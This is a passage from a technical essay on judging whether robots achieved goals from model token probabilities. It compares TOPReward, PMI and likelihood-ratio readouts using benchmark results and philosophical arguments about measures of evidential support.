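TOPReward, the true/false method of Chen and colleagues introduced earlier, is the main current example of this approach in robotics. To follow an attempt over time, the researchers cut the video off at evenly spaced points and score each shortened version separately:

r(t) = log P("True" | the video up to time t, the instruction)

Unlike their success-detection score, this uses the probability of "True" alone, without taking account of "False".

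They also built a benchmark, ManiRewardBench, with 130 real tasks on four kinds of robot, such as folding a towel and building a pyramid of blocks. Their main measure is the rank correlation between the score and time, which equals 1 if the score rises at every step of the video and −1 if it falls at every step. They calculated it on 497 successful episodes covering 113 of the tasks, and on 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings.

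For comparison, they ran Generative Value Learning (GVL), in which a model receives a video's frames in shuffled order and writes a completion percentage for each. They also ran Robometer, a reward model trained on robot data.

| Method and model | ManiRewardBench | Open X-Embodiment |
|---|---|---|
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.942 | 0.874 |
| GVL, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.316 | 0.218 |
| TOPReward, Molmo2-8B | 0.619 | 0.525 |
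| GVL, Molmo2-8B | −0.003 | −0.019 |
| TOPReward, Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.864 | 0.890 |
| TOPReward, Gemini-2.5-Pro | – | 0.430 |
| GVL, Gemini-2.5-Pro | – | 0.572 |
| Robometer, 4B | 0.858 | 0.838 |

With the same small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the correlation was 0.942 for the token probability and 0.316 for the written percentages. Chen and colleagues conclude that such models understand the videos better than you would think from their written percentages, because they are poor at following instructions and producing accurate numbers. This is plausible, especially since TOPReward lost its advantage with Gemini, a stronger model that can write sensible percentages. But some of the difference may come from what the two methods show the model. GVL shuffles the frames, while TOPReward keeps them in order and bases its later scores on longer stretches of video.

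### What rank correlation leaves open

A rank correlation with time can't show that a score responds to the goal. In a successful episode the robot usually gets closer to finishing as time passes, so a program that only counted frames would get a perfect correlation of 1. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add tests with incorrect instructions.

The measure also penalises a judge who answers the question correctly. A half-folded towel does not count as folded, so the probability that the robot has completed the task should stay near zero until the end and then jump towards one. If a judge gave 0 at the first nine of ten cut-off points and 1 at the last, the rank correlation would be only about 0.52. TOPReward's smooth curves therefore measure something closer to progress than to the probability of success. Taking logarithms helps to make the curves smooth by magnifying changes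 among very small probabilities.

To test what the correlation misses, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, made 500 simulated videos in which a robot moves one of two objects. They scored each video once with the correct instruction and once with an instruction to move the other object, which the robot never approached. Given the correct instructions, R²VLM, a trained reward model, had a correlation of 0.916. But its average peak score with the wrong instructions was higher than its average final score with the correct ones.

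TOPReward with Qwen3-VL-8B did better on this comparison. Its correlation was 0.930, and the average final probability of "True" with the correct instruction exceeded the average peak with the wrong one by 0.685. But with the wrong instruction, its score still rose during about 63% of the video's duration. The goal therefore strongly affected the level of the score, but had much less effect on whether the score was rising or falling. The progress curves lose the level because each episode is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 on the wrong task and a rise from 0.01 to 0.8 on the right one would both become curves from 0 to 1.

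On harder tasks, even the level of the probability can mislead. In *D&A*, Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026) collected 27 successful and 27 failed attempts at 14 tasks, including building a tower of exactly five blocks. They scored how well each method ranked the attempts, from −1 to 1. TOPReward scored 0.24, and their own method, in which a model describes the video without knowing the instruction and then assesses the description, scored 0.67. In one pair of videos, a robot tries to press the enter key, and only a small change on the computer screen distinguishes success from failure. TOPReward gave both videos high scores.

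The comparison varied the model as well as the readout, since TOPReward ran on an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model and the new method on the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. Asking Gemini 3 Flash to write down progress scores gave 0.44. Memmel and colleagues attribute the errors of existing methods to a bias towards assuming success. TOPReward's prompt may encourage such a bias, because it contains a statement that the robot completes the task, followed by a question about whether this is true.

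### Sensitivity to the prompt

Developers train chat models on conversations formatted with a chat template, which uses special markers to show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Chen and colleagues got their best results without the template. When they added it, the average correlation on three of their datasets fell from 0.945 to 0.500 for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 0.652 to 0.523 for Molmo2-8B. On the videos of a two-armed robot, the correlation for Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 0.947 to 0.269. The videos, instructions and models were the same, so the evidence about the task had not changed.

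Engineers can't always avoid the template. Google's interface for Gemini imposes one, which may explain part of TOPReward's weak result there. Memmel and colleagues report that token probabilities are unavailable for Gemini 3. TOPReward also did poorly on a newer open model, Qwen3.6-27B, where Hu and colleagues tried several prompts and templates and report a correlation of only 0.452. They suspect the formatting but did not isolate the cause.

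The choice of answer word also affects how well the method works. Chen and colleagues chose "True" because, of the tokens they compared, its average probability differed most between successful and failed episodes. "Yes" separated the two groups less well, although it should express the same judgement. The method needs no training, but they used known outcomes to choose the word. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes scores from untrained models, including TOPReward's, as closer to a "semantic prior" than to a calibrated measure of progress.

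Training on labelled attempts helps, at least on familiar robots. RoboJev started from a model that already gave true/false decisions and was trained on 52,598 episodes. On 268 new episodes from a robot in its training data, RoboJev scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 99.3% of the time, compared with 97.9% for the original model. Balanced accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 (the average of accuracy on successes and on failures) improved more, from 88.1% to 95.2%. On 459 episodes from unfamiliar laboratories and robots, however, RoboJev ranked attempts no better than the original model, with 89.0% against 90.0%.

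### From a probability to a verdict

Sometimes an engineer wants a plain yes or no. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, use GPT-5.5 as a verifier without training it further. They show it images from before the attempt, of the finished task and from the attempt, and it outputs 1 for success or 0 for failure. On 20 images of a simulated faucet task, its accuracy was 100% with the two reference images and 42% without them. When the robot's arm was in an unusual position, the verifier identified only 20% of successes even with the references, so Liu and colleagues select the image that most resembles a successful one. On all 12 simulated tasks, robots that learnt from these verdicts and a reward for exploration outperformed robots that learnt from five trained reward models.

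A flat verdict of this kind still involves a threshold. If the verifier outputs the more probable digit, a 1 means that its renormalised probability of success was above 0.5. Many philosophers think ordinary belief works similarly. On the threshold view, also called the Lockean thesis, to believe something is to have a degree of belief in it above some threshold, perhaps 0.95. On this view, a judge should report "achieved" whenever the posterior is high enough.

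The lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961, is a problem for this view. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. Someone with a threshold of 0.95 therefore believes of each ticket that it will lose. If believing several things commits a person to believing them all together, this person is committed to believing that no ticket will win, while knowing that one will.

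The same can happen with goals. Suppose a delivery agent's log shows that exactly one of 1,000 parcels went to the wrong address, but not which one. For each parcel, the posterior probability that it reached the right address is 0.999, so the judge reports "achieved" for all of them, which contradicts the log. Raising the threshold to 0.9995 would solve the problem for this log, but not for one that shows a single error among 10,000 parcels. Only a threshold of 1 avoids the contradiction for every log, and a model that gives some probability to every token can never reach it.

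Kyburg responded by denying that someone who believes each of several things must believe all of them together. For an engineer, this means that a goal with many parts needs a question about the whole goal. If an agent has to complete 20 steps and each independently has a 0.96 probability of having succeeded, every step passes a threshold of 0.95, but the probability that the agent completed all of them is only 0.44. Another response, associated with the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is to use probabilities instead of flat beliefs. The posteriors for the parcels add up to 999 expected deliveries, which agrees with the log. The engineer can still decide whether to check a particular parcel by comparing its posterior with a threshold based on costs, without committing to the claim that every parcel arrived.

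Some philosophers instead hold that a high probability is not enough for belief when there is no evidence about the particular case. On their view, nobody should flatly believe before the draw that their own ticket will lose, however large the lottery. Suppose the household robot switches on its lamp 99 times out of 100, and one day the camera records only darkness because its lens cap is on. The posterior probability that the robot switched on the lamp is still 0.99. That is the right number to use when deciding whether to send someone to check the lamp, but the film did not affect it.

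## Third view: measure how much the record raised the probability

In the lens-cap example, the film left the probability of success at 0.99, so its PMI is zero. People who favour PMI think this score is right because they want a readout to measure what the record contributed, and a dark screen contributed nothing. They also want to remove the effect of the goal's wording. An unusual phrase has a low probability with or without the record, so dividing one probability by the other should cancel out its rarity.

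The table shows this calculation for the sentence "the robot peeled the apple", using the invented token probabilities from earlier and a second invented set for a blank film.

| | the | robot | peeled | the | apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the film | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| After a blank film | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Ratio | 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The ratios multiply to 125, so the PMI is the natural logarithm of 125, or 4.83. Both occurrences of "the" add nothing to the score, as they should. But "robot" raises it more than "peeled" does, only because the blank film showed no robot.

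Linguists first used PMI to find pairs of words that go together. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) describes how Kenneth Church and Patrick Hanks in 1990 compared how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. The verb "drink" had a high PMI with the object "coffee", and "answer" had one with "telephone". A high score showed that two words were related, but an engineer needs to know more than whether a goal and a film are related.

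### Surface-form competition

Holtzman and colleagues proposed PMI as a way of getting language models to answer multiple-choice questions. Their main example asks what someone who wants to be submerged in water should use, and offers a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. Only the whirlpool bath makes sense. But a model given only the question spreads its probability over everything that might come next. Much of it goes to "bathtub", a more common word for nearly the same thing, which is not among the options. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" may get more.

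This is called surface-form competition. In another example from Holtzman and colleagues, the question is which nation in North America is the most populous. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but if "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", it gives "Canada" the higher probability.

Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.002 after the question about water and 0.00001 after a neutral prompt, while "puddle" has probabilities of 0.004 and 0.0004. The question makes "whirlpool bath" 200 times as probable and "puddle" only ten times as probable, so PMI selects "whirlpool bath", the right answer, even though "puddle" has the higher string probability.

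This works perfectly only on a condition that is easy to state. Write s for the share of an idea's probability that goes to one particular wording. The string probability is then the probability of the idea multiplied by s. If s is the same with and without the record, it cancels:

P(g | E) / P(g) = [P(idea | E) × s] / [P(idea) × s] = P(idea | E) / P(idea)

If the record changes s, the cancellation is incomplete. For example, a film captioned "skin removed" makes "the robot removed the apple's skin" a more natural description than "the robot peeled the apple", so the two sentences would get different PMI scores even though they mean the same thing.

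### Domain-conditional PMI

The first difficulty for Holtzman and colleagues was the denominator. A model's estimate of how probable a phrase is with no context at all varies wildly, because developers do not train models to begin a document in the middle of a sentence. The researchers therefore kept a short piece of the prompt, which they call the domain premise. Writing x for the question and y for an answer, their score is

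P(y | x) / P(y | domain premise)

For the unfinished sentence "The bar closed because", the domain premise is just "because". The score then measures how much more probable an answer is as a reason for the bar's closing than as a reason for an unspecified event. In the apple example, a baseline prompt that already mentioned a robot and an apple might bring the ratios for those two words down to 1, leaving only the ratio of 5 for "peeled" and lowering the PMI from 4.83 to 1.61. The choice of baseline prompt therefore matters a great deal, and a later section returns to it.

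They tested the score on 13 datasets, some with more than one part, using four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-3 without further training. These models are old, but the comparison remains the fullest test of the idea. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest GPT-3 (175 billion parameters). The "baseline alone" column gives the percentage when the model never sees the question and the method picks the answer most probable after the domain premise.

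| Dataset | Guessing | Baseline alone | String probability | Length-averaged | Domain-conditional PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science exam questions) | 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 50 | 56.0 | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 |
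| ARC-Easy (easier science exam questions) | 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag (continuations of a passage) | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

With this model, PMI was best or tied for best on ten of the 16 parts. Length averaging, the runner-up, managed three.

The baseline column helps explain where PMI does well and where it does badly. On OpenBookQA the most familiar answer is right only 10.6% of the time, much less often than a random guess would be, so familiarity is misleading and removing its effect helps a lot. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, familiar answers are right more often than chance, and PMI discards that information. Holtzman and colleagues found that many correct answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases. In HellaSwag, a program wrote the wrong continuations, and many of them are strange whatever passage comes before. COPA doesn't quite fit the pattern, since PMI helped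 there even though the baseline did slightly better than chance.

### Turning the question round

To show that competition between wordings was the cause, Holtzman and colleagues rewrote COPA to remove that competition. In an original item, the model chooses between "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" as the continuation of "The bar closed because". In the flipped version, the model reads "It was crowded so" or "It was 3 AM so", and the researchers compare the probability of "the bar closed" after each. Because the scored continuation is the same in both cases, the two answers no longer compete for probability.

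They then changed "3 AM" to "3:30 AM", which is just as good a reason for a bar to close. In the original format, the log-probability of the answer fell from about −16 to about −20, which makes the "3:30 AM" wording about 55 times less probable if the logarithms are natural. In the flipped format, the log-probability of "the bar closed" was about −12 for both times.

PMI should have the same effect without any rewriting. By Bayes' theorem, it equals log [P(x | y) / P(x)]. For a fixed record x, P(x) is the same for every option y, so the option with the highest PMI is the one under which the record is most probable, whatever the options' own probabilities. Statisticians call this way of choosing maximum likelihood.

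The accuracy figures support the explanation less well than the example does. String probability, length averaging and PMI all got identical scores on flipped COPA, but they had to, because they differ only when the continuations differ. If competition had been holding string probability back, it should have done better on the flipped version than on the original. Averaged over the eight models, its accuracy was 71.9% on the original and 72.7% on the flipped version, while PMI reached 74.8% on the original. For the largest model, flipping lowered string probability's accuracy from 85.2% to 83.6%. Holtzman and colleagues point out that the original sentences are more natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit of flipping. Even so, PMI seems to have gained from something besides the removal of competition.

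*PromptNCE* (2026) describes a way of getting at PMI without scoring any wording. The researchers give the model a record and K labels, of which one is the true label and the others are random draws from the labels' ordinary distribution, and ask which is the true one. Ideally, the probability that label i is the true one is

[P(yᵢ | x) / P(yᵢ)] / Σⱼ [P(yⱼ | x) / P(yⱼ)]

The denominator is the same for all the labels, so the logarithm of the model's answer for each label differs from that label's PMI by the same constant. Suppose a film makes "peel the apple" 20 times as probable as before, makes "wash the apple" four times as probable, and halves the probabilities of "switch on the lamp" and "shelve the cup". The ratios add up to 25, so an ideal model would divide each ratio by 25 and give the four labels 0.80, 0.16, 0.02 and 0.02.

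Like any multiple-choice question, this setup assumes that one of the options is right. A film of a robot that tried to peel an apple and failed may still fit "peel the apple" better than the other three options. The method would then identify what the robot was trying to do, which an engineer usually knows already, but not whether it succeeded.

### Listing the options

If competition between wordings is the problem, one could also tell the model which wordings are allowed. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) examined this alternative in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, first working out how much harm the competition can do.

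Let M be the total probability that the model gives to the listed options. Synonyms of the options can have taken at most 1 − M. In the worst case all of that belongs to the runner-up, so competition cannot have changed the model's choice if

1 − M < P(first option) − P(second option)

For example, if "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left over. Even if all of that went to synonyms of "puddle", their total would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still be more probable. The same test applies to yes/no readouts. In the earlier example, yes totalled 0.36 and no totalled 0.12. The leftover 0.52 is more than the lead of 0.24, so the longer replies could in principle have reversed the verdict.

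Wiegreffe and colleagues measured M for six models on three sets of questions. M was usually tiny when the prompt didn't include the options. With the options listed by letter and one worked example, M came close to 100% for every model. For models trained to follow instructions, with two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of answers.

Accuracy did not always rise with M. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the rank correlation between M and accuracy across prompts was 1.00 for FLAN-T5, a model trained on instructions, but −0.84 for a smaller version of GPT-3 trained only to predict text. The GPT-3 model did best when given the question alone, perhaps because a list of lettered options looks less like ordinary writing. Listing the options showed which strings were acceptable, but the models still had to work out the correct one from the question,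 and a high M does not help with that.

PMI always improved accuracy when the prompt left out the options, but it generally made the strongest models less accurate when the prompt listed them. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend listing the options and not using PMI for models trained on instructions, and using PMI with the options left out for models that only predict text.

They also argue that PMI replaces one kind of competition with another. It ranks options by P(x | y), so all the questions that y could answer compete for probability. An answer that fits many questions, such as "water" in a science quiz, gets a lower score on each of them. Likewise, a goal statement that suits many films would score lower than a narrower one, even after a film that clearly showed success.

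### What evaluators do now

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for testing language models, still requires PMI for OpenBookQA, ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, whose answers often contain unexpected phrases. For five other datasets, it requires dividing the log-probability by the number of characters. These choices draw on a comparison of four ways of scoring unlisted options on 15 models. PMI did best for all 15 on OpenBookQA and for two-thirds on ARC-Challenge, while dividing by the number of characters did best for all 15 on HellaSwag.

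Gu and colleagues use neither on yes/no questions. PMI could correct a model's general preference for "yes", but they argue that a model should be able to produce such common words without help. Their standard also runs every test a second time with the options listed and lettered, and keeps the better result. For strong models, listing the options changes the score far more than any correction to the probabilities does. Llama3-70B scored 69.0% on ARC-Challenge without listed options and 93.7% with them.

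Later work has mostly moved away from PMI. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, uses lettered options for many of its main tests. For small experimental models, it uses the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length in bytes, with no baseline. Some papers still use PMI. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) follows the OLMES rule, with "Answer:" as the baseline prompt. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) subtracts the log-probability of each option after a neutral prompt. It also reports that three scoring rules agreed on only 58.0% and 63.4% of choices, so using PMI can easily change a result.

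Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared scoring methods by how useful they are for following a model's training. By their criteria, a good score should rise as training continues, stand out clearly from chance and rank models consistently. In tests with 26 small models, PMI won 66% of its comparisons on standing out from chance but only 18% on rising steadily. With three larger models, it won only 17% on standing out from chance. Qian and colleagues recommend character averaging, though its advantage was small and they could test PMI on only some of their tasks. A score could also be informative about training without being right about individual answers.

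Wording still affects the results whichever correction evaluators use. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so both should know the same things. The models did equally well on ARC-Easy questions when they wrote out their own answers, but the English model led by 5.3 percentage points when the researchers scored listed answers by string probability. PMI reduced the gap only to 4.4 points, and averaging over characters or tokens widened it.

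Their alternative is to write about five paraphrases of every option and score each option by its most probable version. In a later comparison with better prompts, this reduced the gap on ARC-Easy from 2.3 points to 0.3. They found the same sensitivity to wording in models with up to 120 billion parameters. An engineer could do the same with goal statements, but would have to paraphrase the statement of failure as well as the statement of success. Otherwise the paraphrases would raise only the score for success.

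### Milne's argument

Among philosophers, PMI's defenders have included John Maynard Keynes and Paul Horwich. The best-known argument for it comes from Milne (1996), in a paper whose title is its conclusion: *log[P(h/eb)/P(h/b)] Is the One True Measure of Confirmation*. Here h is the hypothesis, e the evidence and b whatever is already known. Milne lists five conditions that a measure of support should meet:

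1. It is positive if the evidence raises the probability of the hypothesis, negative if the evidence lowers it, and zero if the evidence makes no difference.
2. It depends only on the probabilities of the hypothesis, the evidence and their logical combinations.
3. It never falls when the hypothesis makes the evidence more probable and the overall probability of the evidence stays the same. It never rises when the evidence becomes more probable overall and its probability under the hypothesis stays the same.
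4. When evidence comes in two parts, the support from the whole depends in a regular way on the support from the first part and the further support from the second. If the total is zero, the two parts cancel exactly.
5. If two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the evidence supports them equally.

Only the log-ratio measure satisfies all five conditions. Roughly, the second and fifth conditions make the measure depend only on P(E | G) and P(E), and the others then make it depend only on their ratio. Ratios multiply when evidence comes in parts. If the first half of a film doubles the probability of success and the second half triples the new probability, the whole film multiplies the original by six. The fourth condition requires the amounts of support to add up, and the logarithm turns multiplication into addition: log 2 + log 3 = log 6. An engineer could therefore score a film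 in segments and sum the results.

*Milne's Argument for the Log-Ratio Measure* (Huber 2008) shows that Milne's result depends on his choice of conditions. Suppose the fifth condition requires equal support for two hypotheses only when the evidence is equally probable given either hypothesis and also equally probable given the negation of either. With matching changes to the third condition, the same proof singles out the logarithm of the likelihood ratio instead. The log-ratio measure compares P(E | G) with P(E), while the likelihood ratio compares it with P(E | not-G). Milne's conditions don't settle which comparison to use, because the fifth already assumes that P(E | not-G) has no separate importance.

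Huber suggests treating the two proofs as descriptions of what each measure measures. On this pluralist view, which Joyce also holds, both are correct measures of different things, and someone who needs a number has to decide which of those things matters.

### Symmetry and the ceiling

Bayes' theorem also implies that PMI stays the same when evidence and hypothesis are swapped. Eells and Fitelson (2002), in *Symmetries and Asymmetries in Evidential Support*, argue that no good measure of support should have this property. In their example, learning that a card drawn from an ordinary pack is the seven of spades proves that it is black, but learning that it is black is only weak evidence that it is the seven of spades. PMI is log 2, or 0.69, in both cases.

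We can use the example to test readouts by having a robot draw the card. In the first case, someone tells the robot to draw a black card, and its log shows that it drew the seven of spades. In the second, someone tells it to draw the seven of spades, and its log shows only that the card was black.

| Goal | Log shows | Prior | Posterior | PMI | Difference | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
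| A black card | Seven of spades | 0.50 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.50 | Infinite |
| Seven of spades | A black card | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.69 | 0.019 | 2.04 |

The first robot certainly succeeded and the second almost certainly failed, yet their PMI scores are equal. The first robot scores far higher on both the difference measure and the likelihood ratio.

If B makes A more probable, then A makes B more probable too, as Molnar (2026) points out in *On the symmetry of evidential support*. Nobody disputes this, but people disagree about whether the amounts of support must be equal. Equality was a natural requirement for Church and Hanks's word pairs, since neither "drink" nor "coffee" is evidence for the other and they only wanted to know how strongly the two go together. A film and a goal have different roles, because the engineer has the film and wants to know about the goal.

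PMI cannot exceed −log P(G), so 0.69 is the highest score the first robot's goal can get. If the robot had to draw any card except the ace of spades, a log proving that it succeeded would score only 0.02. The second robot scores about 36 times as much, even though its chance of having succeeded is only one in 26.

A defender of PMI can reply that the low score is accurate, because the log could raise the probability only slightly. That is a fair answer if the aim is to find which logs are worth reading, but not if the engineer wants to know which robots drew the right card.

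Because of the symmetry, the score has a second ceiling, −log P(E), which limits any record that was itself predictable. Philosophers call a more general form of this difficulty the problem of old evidence. The more certain someone already is of a piece of evidence, the less it can raise the probability of anything. Suppose a program prints "done" if and only if it finishes its job properly, which happens 95% of the time. The message proves success, but its PMI is only 0.05.

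## Fourth view: compare success with failure

People who favour the likelihood ratio want a readout to measure how well the record distinguishes success from failure. They divide P(E | G), the probability of the record if the robot succeeded, by P(E | not-G), its probability if the robot failed. The dark film from the covered lens has a ratio of 1, since the film would be dark either way. When a program prints "done" if and only if it finishes its job properly, the message has a PMI of only 0.05 because the program nearly always succeeds, but its likelihood ratio is infinite because it never follows a failure.

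### Weight of evidence

Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, traces this way of measuring evidence to British codebreaking in the Second World War. In 1941 Alan Turing worked with the factor by which a piece of evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis, which is the likelihood ratio. Good, a statistician who was one of Turing's colleagues, calls the logarithm of this factor the weight of evidence. It obeys a simple rule:

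log posterior odds = log prior odds + weight of evidence

Turing measured weight of evidence in decibans, calculated as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor. A factor of 10 is 10 decibans, and a factor of 2 is about 3. Good thinks one deciban is about the smallest weight of evidence that a person can notice.

Good's example is a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six a third of the time. A six is twice as probable with the loaded die, so each six adds 3 decibans in favour of loading. Any other result is four-fifths as probable with the loaded die, so it takes away about 1. Four sixes in ten throws come to about 6.2 decibans, which multiplies the odds of loading by 4.2.

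Suppose a robot has an even chance of putting a cup on a shelf. First a camera and then a scale under the shelf indicate a cup. Each reading is nine times as probable after success as after failure.

| | Before | After the camera | After the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of success | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.988 |
| Weight added (decibans) | – | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| PMI added | – | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Difference added | – | 0.40 | 0.09 |

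The two readings are equally good evidence and have equal weights. On the other two measures, the scale seems to contribute much less only because it came second.

An engineer can add the weights in this way only if the two readings are independent given success and independent given failure. Neighbouring frames of a film usually don't meet this condition. If a reflection looks like a cup in one frame, it probably does in the next, so adding the frames' weights would count the same evidence many times.

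Turing also found that when a hypothesis is false, the average factor in its favour is 1, which provides a way to check such calculations. If the die is fair, for example, the average factor in favour of loading is 1/6 × 2 + 5/6 × 4/5 = 1. An engineer could therefore average the likelihood ratios that a model gives for many known failures. An average far above 1 would suggest that the model overestimates the evidence for success, although a few very large ratios can distort the average in a small sample.

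### Arguments for the ratio

Good argues that the weight of evidence can depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. If the posterior depends only on this weight and the prior, the weight must be an increasing function of the likelihood ratio. PMI fails the first requirement because it uses P(E), which depends partly on the prior probability of success.

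A second argument comes from logic. In *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*, Fitelson revisits the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's project of an inductive logic, which would cover premises that support a conclusion without guaranteeing it. Fitelson requires that support should be greatest when the evidence entails the hypothesis and least when the evidence refutes it, a condition he calls logicality.

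Some measures violate this in another die example, which *On Bayesian Measures of Evidential Support* (Crupi, Tentori and Gonzalez, 2007) uses in a proof. In the first case, learning that a fair die landed on 2 proves that it landed on 2 or higher. In the second, learning that it landed on 1 or 2 leaves only an even chance that it landed on 1. Yet PMI is lower in the first case (0.18 against 1.10), as is the difference measure (0.17 against 0.33). The likelihood ratio is higher in the first case (infinite against 5).

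The philosopher José Zalabardo argued for the likelihood ratio in 2009 by considering false positives. Most people with asthma wheeze, and suppose that just as many of them have a dry cough. Few people without asthma wheeze, but quite a few have a dry cough, so wheezing is better evidence of asthma. PMI and the likelihood ratio agree about this case because it involves only one hypothesis. Zalabardo then extended the principle to different hypotheses. If weight loss is as common among people with lung cancer as wheezing is among people with asthma, but has more false positives, then wheezing should support asthma more than weight loss supports lung cancer. The likelihood ratio always gives this result, but PMI sometimes doesn't.

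### Roche's reply

In *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination*, Roche answers with two cases. In both, the evidence is certain to appear if the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis is false, the probability of the evidence is 0.000005 in the first case and 0.00001 in the second. The likelihood ratios are 200,000 and 100,000, so Zalabardo's principle implies that the first hypothesis gets more support. But the evidence raises the probability of the first hypothesis from 0.99 to almost 1, and the probability of the second from about 0.05 to almost 1. Roche thinks it is at least plausible that the second gets much more support.

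Roche also challenges an example that Zalabardo borrows from George Schlesinger to reject the difference measure. In one case, inspectors find a flaw that raises an aircraft's probability of crashing from one in a billion to one in a hundred. In the other, bad weather raises the risk of death on a military glider mission from 26% to 27%. The two differences are almost equal, although the flaw seems far more significant. Roche changes the second case so that the weather raises a soldier's risk from 1% to 99%. Now the weather seems more significant, and the difference measure gives it the higher score. The likelihood ratio is still higher for the aircraft case, at about ten million to 9,801, and so is PMI.

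Roche concludes that the measures capture different senses of confirmation. PMI and the difference measure reflect how much the evidence raised a probability, while the likelihood ratio measures what Roche calls partial discrimination. For example, two medical tests might always detect their diseases, but one gives a false positive to one healthy person in 20 and the other to one in ten. The first test discriminates better, even if its disease is so common that a positive result raises the probability of disease by less than a positive result on the second test does.

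Roche's distinction seems right for judging goals. A camera angle that clearly shows whether the apple peel broke is a good angle regardless of how often the robot succeeds, so the likelihood ratio is suitable for comparing cameras, logs and other sources of evidence. But a job with a higher ratio isn't necessarily more likely to have been done.

### One record and two goals

Glass and McCartney (2015), in *A New argument for the Likelihood Ratio Measure of Confirmation*, replace Zalabardo's principle with a weaker one about a single piece of evidence. Under this principle, evidence that is equally probable given either of two hypotheses should give more support to the hypothesis whose falsity would make the evidence less probable.

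Suppose an engineer uses one photograph of a bare apple on a plate to judge whether a robot achieved two goals. The first goal is to peel the apple, with a prior of 0.60, and the second is to peel it in one strip, with a prior of 0.11. The photograph has a probability of 0.9 if the robot achieved either goal. Its probability is 0.01 if the robot did not peel the apple, but 0.5 if the robot did not peel it in one strip, because the robot may have peeled it in several strips.

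| Goal | P(photo \| achieved) | P(photo \| not achieved) | Posterior | PMI | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peel the apple | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 90 |
| Peel it in one strip | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 1.8 |

PMI is the same for both goals, although the photograph nearly settles whether the first was achieved and is only weak evidence about the second. Roche's counterexample does not apply because there is only one piece of evidence. But the difference measure also satisfies the weaker principle, so Glass and McCartney still need Schlesinger's aircraft example to rule that measure out. Their argument supports the likelihood ratio over PMI more clearly than over all the other alternatives.

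### An interval scale

On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences mean the same thing anywhere on the scale. In *Confirmation Measures and Sensitivity*, Olav Vassend uses a short derivation to argue that only the log likelihood ratio could be such a scale.

Write f(p, q) for a measure of support that depends on the prior p and the posterior q. Suppose that a small error changes p to p + εp(1 − p), where ε is the size of the error. If the resulting change in f depends only on ε, then

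∂f/∂p = k / [p(1 − p)]

for some constant k. Integrating gives k log [p / (1 − p)], which is k times the log of the prior odds. The same reasoning applies to q. Since f has to be zero when p and q are equal, the two terms must have opposite signs, and f is a multiple of the log posterior odds minus the log prior odds. This is the log likelihood ratio.

The result depends on the form of the error. The same steps lead to the difference measure if the error is a fixed amount, and to PMI if it is proportional to p. Vassend prefers p(1 − p) because it treats a hypothesis and its negation alike, keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, and matches the variance of an observed frequency. The last reason is the weakest, because statisticians usually measure sampling error by the square root of the variance. That would lead to another measure, based on arcsines, although errors of that form could push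 a probability above 1. So the argument gives a good reason to add and subtract log likelihood ratios for someone who already accepts that errors in success and failure should count alike and shrink like p(1 − p) near certainty.

### A rival measure: how much doubt the record removed

Crupi and colleagues propose a different measure, which they call Z. It says how far the probability moved as a share of how far it could have moved:

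Z = (q − p) / (1 − p) if the record raised the probability

Z = (q − p) / p if the record lowered it

A record that proves success scores 1, one that proves failure scores −1, and an irrelevant one scores 0. Here are the household robot's three goals again:

| Goal | Prior | Posterior | Likelihood ratio | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: switch on the lamp | 0.90 | 0.99 | 11 | 0.90 |
| B: peel the apple in one strip | 0.01 | 0.20 | 24.75 | 0.19 |
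| C: put the cup on the shelf | 0.50 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.98 |

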